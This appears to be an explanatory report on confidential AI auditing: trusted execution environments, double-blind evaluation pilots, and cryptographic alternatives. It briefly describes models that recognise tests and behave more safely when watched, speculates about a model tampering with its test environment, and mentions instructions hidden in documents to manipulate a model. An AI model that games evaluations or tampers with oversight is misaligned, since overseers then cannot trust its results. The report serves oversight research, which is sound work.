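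Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that, according to sources, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

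A company can fairly remove a detail that would help a competitor and that readers don't need. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, how a developer trained a model may explain why it misbehaves. A source familiar with past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how a compromise can work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR could state at the top of the public report whether the cuts had affected anything important to its conclusions. METR said they had not, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers can't check that statement, but they can hold METR responsible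 if it turns out to be false.

METR also admitted that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A contract clause about publication rights would not remove this pressure, because an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to avoid upsetting companies. A legal right of entry would reduce the pressure. Sending the full report to a regulator as well as the company's board, which *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests for some cases, would also help, because someone outside the company could then judge whether a redaction protected a secret or hid a risk.

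## Evaluating a secret model with secret tests

An auditor who wants to reuse a test has as much reason to hide its questions as the developer has to hide the weights. A developer that has seen a test question asking for help attacking a water company, for example, can train its model to refuse that exact wording. The model will then pass the test even if it still helps anyone who phrases the request differently.

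Ordinary testing requires either the auditor to reveal its questions or the developer to share its weights. If the auditor uses the developer's API, the developer can read every question. If the auditor runs the model itself, it needs a copy of the weights, and *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case of a developer handing over a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. Developers usually offer a contract and a promise not to log the questions. That may deter cheating, but questions can also enter training data by accident. The paper cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and a later study in which leaks inflated scores more in larger models.

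Some test questions are also sensitive in themselves. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) gives cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies as examples. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could keep both the model and the questions secret. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the questions into a machine that neither can read, the test runs there, and only the result comes out.

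### From the audit to the answer

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype of such a system, built at the University of Cambridge. The design also gives each user proof that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The remaining steps run in freshly started TEEs, and each party checks a TEE's attestation before sending it anything.

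1. **Prepare.** This stage is optional. The developer sends the encrypted model to a TEE, which quantises it, meaning that it stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The TEE hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that the small one came from the large one. It returns the small version to the developer, still encrypted.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs them in a sandbox, a walled-off area that stops malicious code in either from tampering with the rest of the system. One aggregate result comes out. The TEE signs a statement that ties this result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the statement goes into a transparency log.
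3. **Serve.** Another TEE downloads the earlier statements from the log. When the developer loads a model, the TEE compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they don't match. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement linking the model, its audit result, the prompt and the answer.

With the serve stage, nobody has to trust the developer's claim that customers use the audited model. The stage also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. A user who gets a dangerous answer can take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the same kind of record in court after an accident to prove that an auditor had tested the model that was driving.

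The statement has to cover more than the weights, because the same weights behave differently with another system prompt or a filter switched off. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a fuller record for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The agency hides the model and the scoring rubric so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them, but a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the rubric it declared. The signed record would identify the model, the rubric, the prompt template, the time and the score.

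It would also contain a hash of the application file as submitted and a hash of the cleaned text the model read. The agency needs to clean the file because an applicant can hide instructions to the model in white text or metadata. With both hashes and a report of what the agency removed, an appeal board can check whether the cleaning also removed part of the applicant's case. Safety audits face a similar problem whenever a developer's software alters a test question before the model reads it.

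### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which gave them no protected GPU, so the model ran on an ordinary processor with its weights compressed to four bits each. For comparison, they ran the compressed model without an enclave on two machines, one with the same number of processor cores and one with the same hourly price. They also ran the uncompressed model on a GPU.

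| | Enclave | No enclave, same cores | No enclave, same price | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The prototype costs about 48 times as much as a GPU ($5.80 ÷ $0.12). The paper puts the ratio at 21.7, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61 ÷ $0.12). Most of the gap comes from running without a GPU. On the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by only a tenth, but it more than doubled the cost because it needs a larger machine with some cores left for the host.

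The enclave's overhead matters little for a single audit. If the answers to a benchmark came to 100,000 tokens, the enclave would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes, and the run would cost less than six dollars. The overhead would matter more when serving users, who would have to wait for a model that writes one or two words a second. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five. Asad and Grunseid later measured a much lower overhead on protected GPUs, so overhead is no longer a good reason to reject the design.

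### Testing Gemini with unseen questions

OpenMined, a non-profit, has spent nearly a decade on PySyft, open-source software that lets organisations run a joint computation on data they don't show each other. It first tried PySyft on an AI evaluation in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial, in which neither side risked a real secret. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and the test consisted of five rows from a biology dataset.

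Even with everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing and approving the evaluation. Participants said they had seen too much technical detail and wanted something closer to the padlock icon in a web browser.

Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on 27 August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller ones, and it ran on a protected H100 GPU in Google's cloud. Two organisations tested it:

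- AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

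According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. In the AILuminate test, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses.

Code was harder to handle than data. Each side wants to read any program that will access its secret, but the other side's program may be secret too. *Double Blind Evals* describes a compromise in which a party blacks out the sensitive parts of its code and an automatic checker confirms that those parts call only functions on an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. If no function on the list can send data out of the machine, the hidden code can't either, however it combines them.

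Google's serving software for Gemini contained too many proprietary functions to rewrite for the project, so some of the code received neither human inspection nor the automatic check. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The source code for the machine's operating system is public, but outsiders could not rebuild the system to confirm its measurement.

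These gaps matter because AVERI was hiding its questions from Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the attestation. *Double Blind Evals* explains that a TEE protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude against them. That reassures a customer who shares a cloud company with strangers, but AVERI needed protection from the cloud company itself. If Google had been determined to read the questions, it could have tried in several places. The arrangement protects much better against accidental leaks, since no readable question should have reached a log that might later be used for training. Such leaks are arguably more common than deliberate ones, so the pilot was a real improvement on a promise not to log.

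The paper gives no scores, so it demonstrates a method but provides no evidence of how safe Gemini is. It identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, as in 2024. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, which may help make some of that negotiation routine.

The paper speculates that if an advanced model tampered with its own test environment, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This looks too optimistic, because a measurement taken at launch can't reveal later tampering. The machine would have to keep measuring itself throughout the test.

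### Questions about private files

An auditor may also need to check things that no benchmark covers, such as whether a company's internal tests match its published description of them. Rowstron's Agentic Witnessing system could help here. It runs an AI auditor in a TEE and limits it to one-word answers about private files. The outside party's own AI agent breaks a broad question into narrow ones and chooses each new question based on the last answer.

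In Rowstron's test on 21 computer science projects, each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and covered five broad questions, which the agent turned into 23 to 54 narrow ones. Two of the broad questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether the paper's results came from that code. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, the system answered no all 42 times. With the right paper, it answered yes 37 times out of 42, and the other five answers seemed correct when Rowstron checked them. The system also found that Rowstron's own draft described a limit on questions that was not yet in the code.

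The system was less reliable on matters of judgement. The other three questions were whether the code looked complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. None of these depends on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. For one project, the system answered that the code didn't implement the paper but looked complete. A regulator would have received a valid signature on both answers, although a Google coding agent with full access to the same files found that the source files were empty shells.

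Rowstron's computer had no TEE, so the software simulated one. The experiment therefore tests the auditor's judgement but not the hardware protection. The design protects only the company's secrets. At the end of a session, the auditor program writes a log that includes every question and encrypts it with the company's key. The company needs this log to defend itself in a dispute, but the log also reveals the outsiders' questions. This does little harm if each investigation asks new questions, but it would ruin a benchmark meant for reuse.

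### Cryptography instead of trusted hardware

The methods described so far rely on chips whose protections researchers have repeatedly broken. Cryptographers have two main alternatives, and each solves a different part of the problem.

In a zero-knowledge evaluation, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the test, and produces a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint gave the test answers. Anyone can check the proof without rerunning the model or seeing its weights. The method doesn't use a chip maker's signing key. If the developer later serves a model with the same kind of proof, users can confirm that its fingerprint matches the tested model's.

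However, whoever produces the proof needs both the weights and the questions, so if the developer produces it, the developer sees the questions. The current model's score can still be sound, because the developer fixed the weights in advance, but the auditor can't safely reuse the questions on the next model.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. A proof of a model's answer has to account for every step the model takes to produce it, and a model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token. The nine-second proofs in INTCC, the system for working on sealed data, are quick because they cover only a record of which commands ran. Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers as orders of magnitude slower than running the model in a TEE. In April 2026 Bicakci called them computationally prohibitive for models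 with tens of billions of weights.

Fully homomorphic encryption takes the opposite approach and hides the questions from the machine that answers them. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If E(a) and E(b) are two encrypted numbers, the computer can combine them into a result that only the key holder can open, so that

decrypt(E(a) ⊕ E(b)) = a + b

and a similar rule holds for multiplication. Since a language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, a server can in principle run one on a prompt it can't read.

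Until recently this was too slow to use, and Bicakci judged it impractical by several orders of magnitude for models of this type. On 30 November 2026 Belfort released Bel-0, a research preview that runs Llama 3.1 8B entirely on encrypted data. De Poorter (2026), Belfort's chief executive, reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second, more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. He recommends it more for summarising and classifying documents than for live conversation, and says people should use only test data for now.

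Bel-0 generates two tokens a second, slightly faster than the Cambridge enclave did with the same model, but it needs eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, while the enclave used four ordinary processor cores. If Bel-0 handles one conversation at a time, a benchmark with 100,000 tokens of answers would occupy all eight GPUs for about 14 hours. A government institute could afford that for an important test of a small model, but frontier models are many times larger. Belfort plans to make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029, but the plan depends on hardware that doesn't exist yet.

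If the cost fell far enough, this might be the neatest solution to the double secrecy problem. The weights would stay in the developer's own data centre, the developer could not read the questions, and only the auditor could read the answers. The encryption does not show which model ran, though, and Belfort doesn't claim that it does, so a dishonest developer could switch to a better-behaved model whenever an auditor connected. The auditor would also need proof of the model's identity, which would add to the cost.

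Homomorphic encryption would also restrict a provider's own monitoring more than a TEE does. A provider could run a misuse filter on an encrypted prompt, but the filter's output would also be encrypted. In Bel-0 only the user holds the key, so the provider couldn't read the output even if the filter had detected a planned attack.

Bicakci also considers secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's data. It is about as impractical, because the parties have to exchange messages throughout the computation and the traffic grows quickly with the size of the model. Bicakci suggests running the model in TEEs and keeping the cryptography for small, sensitive steps such as adding up scores.

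| Method | What it proves | What it hides | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | The audited model earned this result and gave this answer, if the hardware is sound | Weights from the auditor, questions from the developer | About 48 times a GPU's cost in the prototype, probably far less on protected GPUs |
| Gemini pilot | The attested software ran the test, though nobody outside Google could inspect all of it | Weights from the evaluators, questions and answers from Google | Mostly staff time |
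| Agentic Witnessing | A known program read these files and gave these answers, if the hardware is sound | Files from the questioner, but not questions from the company | 20 to 85 minutes per audit |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with this fingerprint gave these answers | Weights from everyone else, but not questions from the developer | Prohibitive for large models |
| Homomorphic encryption (Bel-0) | Nothing about which model ran | Questions and answers from the developer | Eight B200 GPUs for two tokens per second |

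TEEs are the only option a developer could use on a large model now, and the only one in the table that both hides the two secrets and identifies the model.

### When a smaller model sits the test

The prepare stage of Attestable Audits lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one. The signed statement proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the Cambridge test, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full model, though the runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

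In a test of dangerous capabilities, that difference would lead the evaluator to underestimate the risk, because a compressed model that has lost some of its skill at planning cyberattacks looks safer than the model customers will use. A regulator could reasonably accept a compressed stand-in when testing whether a model is good enough at something useful, but refuse it when testing whether the model is too good at something harmful.

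The Gemini pilot avoided this problem because it used a small model whose uncompressed weights fit on one GPU. The largest models may not fit on one protected machine, and *Double Blind Evals* names clusters of machines as the next step. Trask and colleagues warned in 2024 that larger clusters would create new leaks, since the timing of messages between GPUs can reveal how a company has built its model.

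### Two secrets in one machine

A double-blind test puts the weights and the questions in the same memory, so one successful attack can expose both. Schnabl and colleagues propose running every stage on several makes of TEE, so that people can later choose which manufacturer to trust. They acknowledge that every extra make is another place from which the secrets can leak.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how steep this trade is. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaking any one make, that the chances are independent, and that a regulator accepts a result only if three makes agree. Then

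chance of a forged result = 0.1³ = 0.1 per cent

chance that the secrets leak = 1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent

With a single make, both chances would be 10 per cent. But different makes don't fail independently, since recent physical attacks worked on both Intel's and AMD's processors, so the extra makes would probably protect the result less than these figures imply. A developer with valuable weights would have good reason to insist on one machine.

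Physical attacks require access to the server, so the party that doesn't host it faces the greater risk. In the Gemini pilot, Google hosted the server, so the weights never left its premises and the evaluators carried most of the risk. Hosting the server in the evaluator's building would shift that risk to the developer, and few developers would agree to it. A cloud company with no stake in the result seems the fairest host, although this would give a third party physical access to the server holding both secrets.

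### Exams and investigations

These methods work best when the auditor can write the whole test in advance. Both sides approve the code once, then the auditor submits the questions and receives the answers or a score. Skilled red-teamers instead try something, study the answer and change their approach, perhaps hundreds of times. A double-blind system could allow that for plain prompts, because a new prompt requires no new code. But an auditor who wants to train a probe, alter the model's activations or fine-tune it needs new code for each idea, and both sides must approve it each time. In 2024, five rows of data took half an hour, a delay that would be hard to tolerate fifty times a week.

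Deeper access may also become more important. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models for deception, warns that some models can distinguish a test from real use and behave more safely when they detect a test. Hiding the questions until the day of the test doesn't prevent this, because a model can recognise an unfamiliar question as a test question. Benchmark prompts may even be easy to recognise, since MLCommons says that experts wrote the prompts for its AILuminate benchmark to be clear-cut and easy to assess, and that they are not real prompts.

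### Whether the test was any good

A signed statement can prove that a model scored 95 per cent on a particular test, but not that the test measured what people think it did. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives the example of a model that solves Mathematical Olympiad problems, from which people may wrongly conclude that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The guide suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. MLCommons warns that a good result on its own benchmark "does not mean that your model is safe".

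Secrecy makes a bad test harder to spot. Researchers can read a public benchmark and point out ambiguous questions, missing hazards or wrong answers in the marking scheme. With a private one, they have to trust whoever wrote it. Schnabl and colleagues partly address this by having a regulator agree to the questions before the audit. An auditor could also publish questions once it has replaced them, as examination boards do, which would let outsiders judge past tests without revealing the questions in the next one.

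Developers can mislead people with perfectly good tests too. *Double Blind Evals* cites a case in which a leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, and then published the best. Random variation alone makes this worthwhile. On a test with 500 questions that a model gets right half the time, the typical chance error is

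√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) = 2.2 percentage points

If their errors were unrelated, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models would on average score about four points too high. A TEE would sign that result like any other. The transparency log in Attestable Audits offers some protection, provided that it includes every run, including the 26 with lower scores. Readers could then see how many attempts the developer made before getting the score it advertised.
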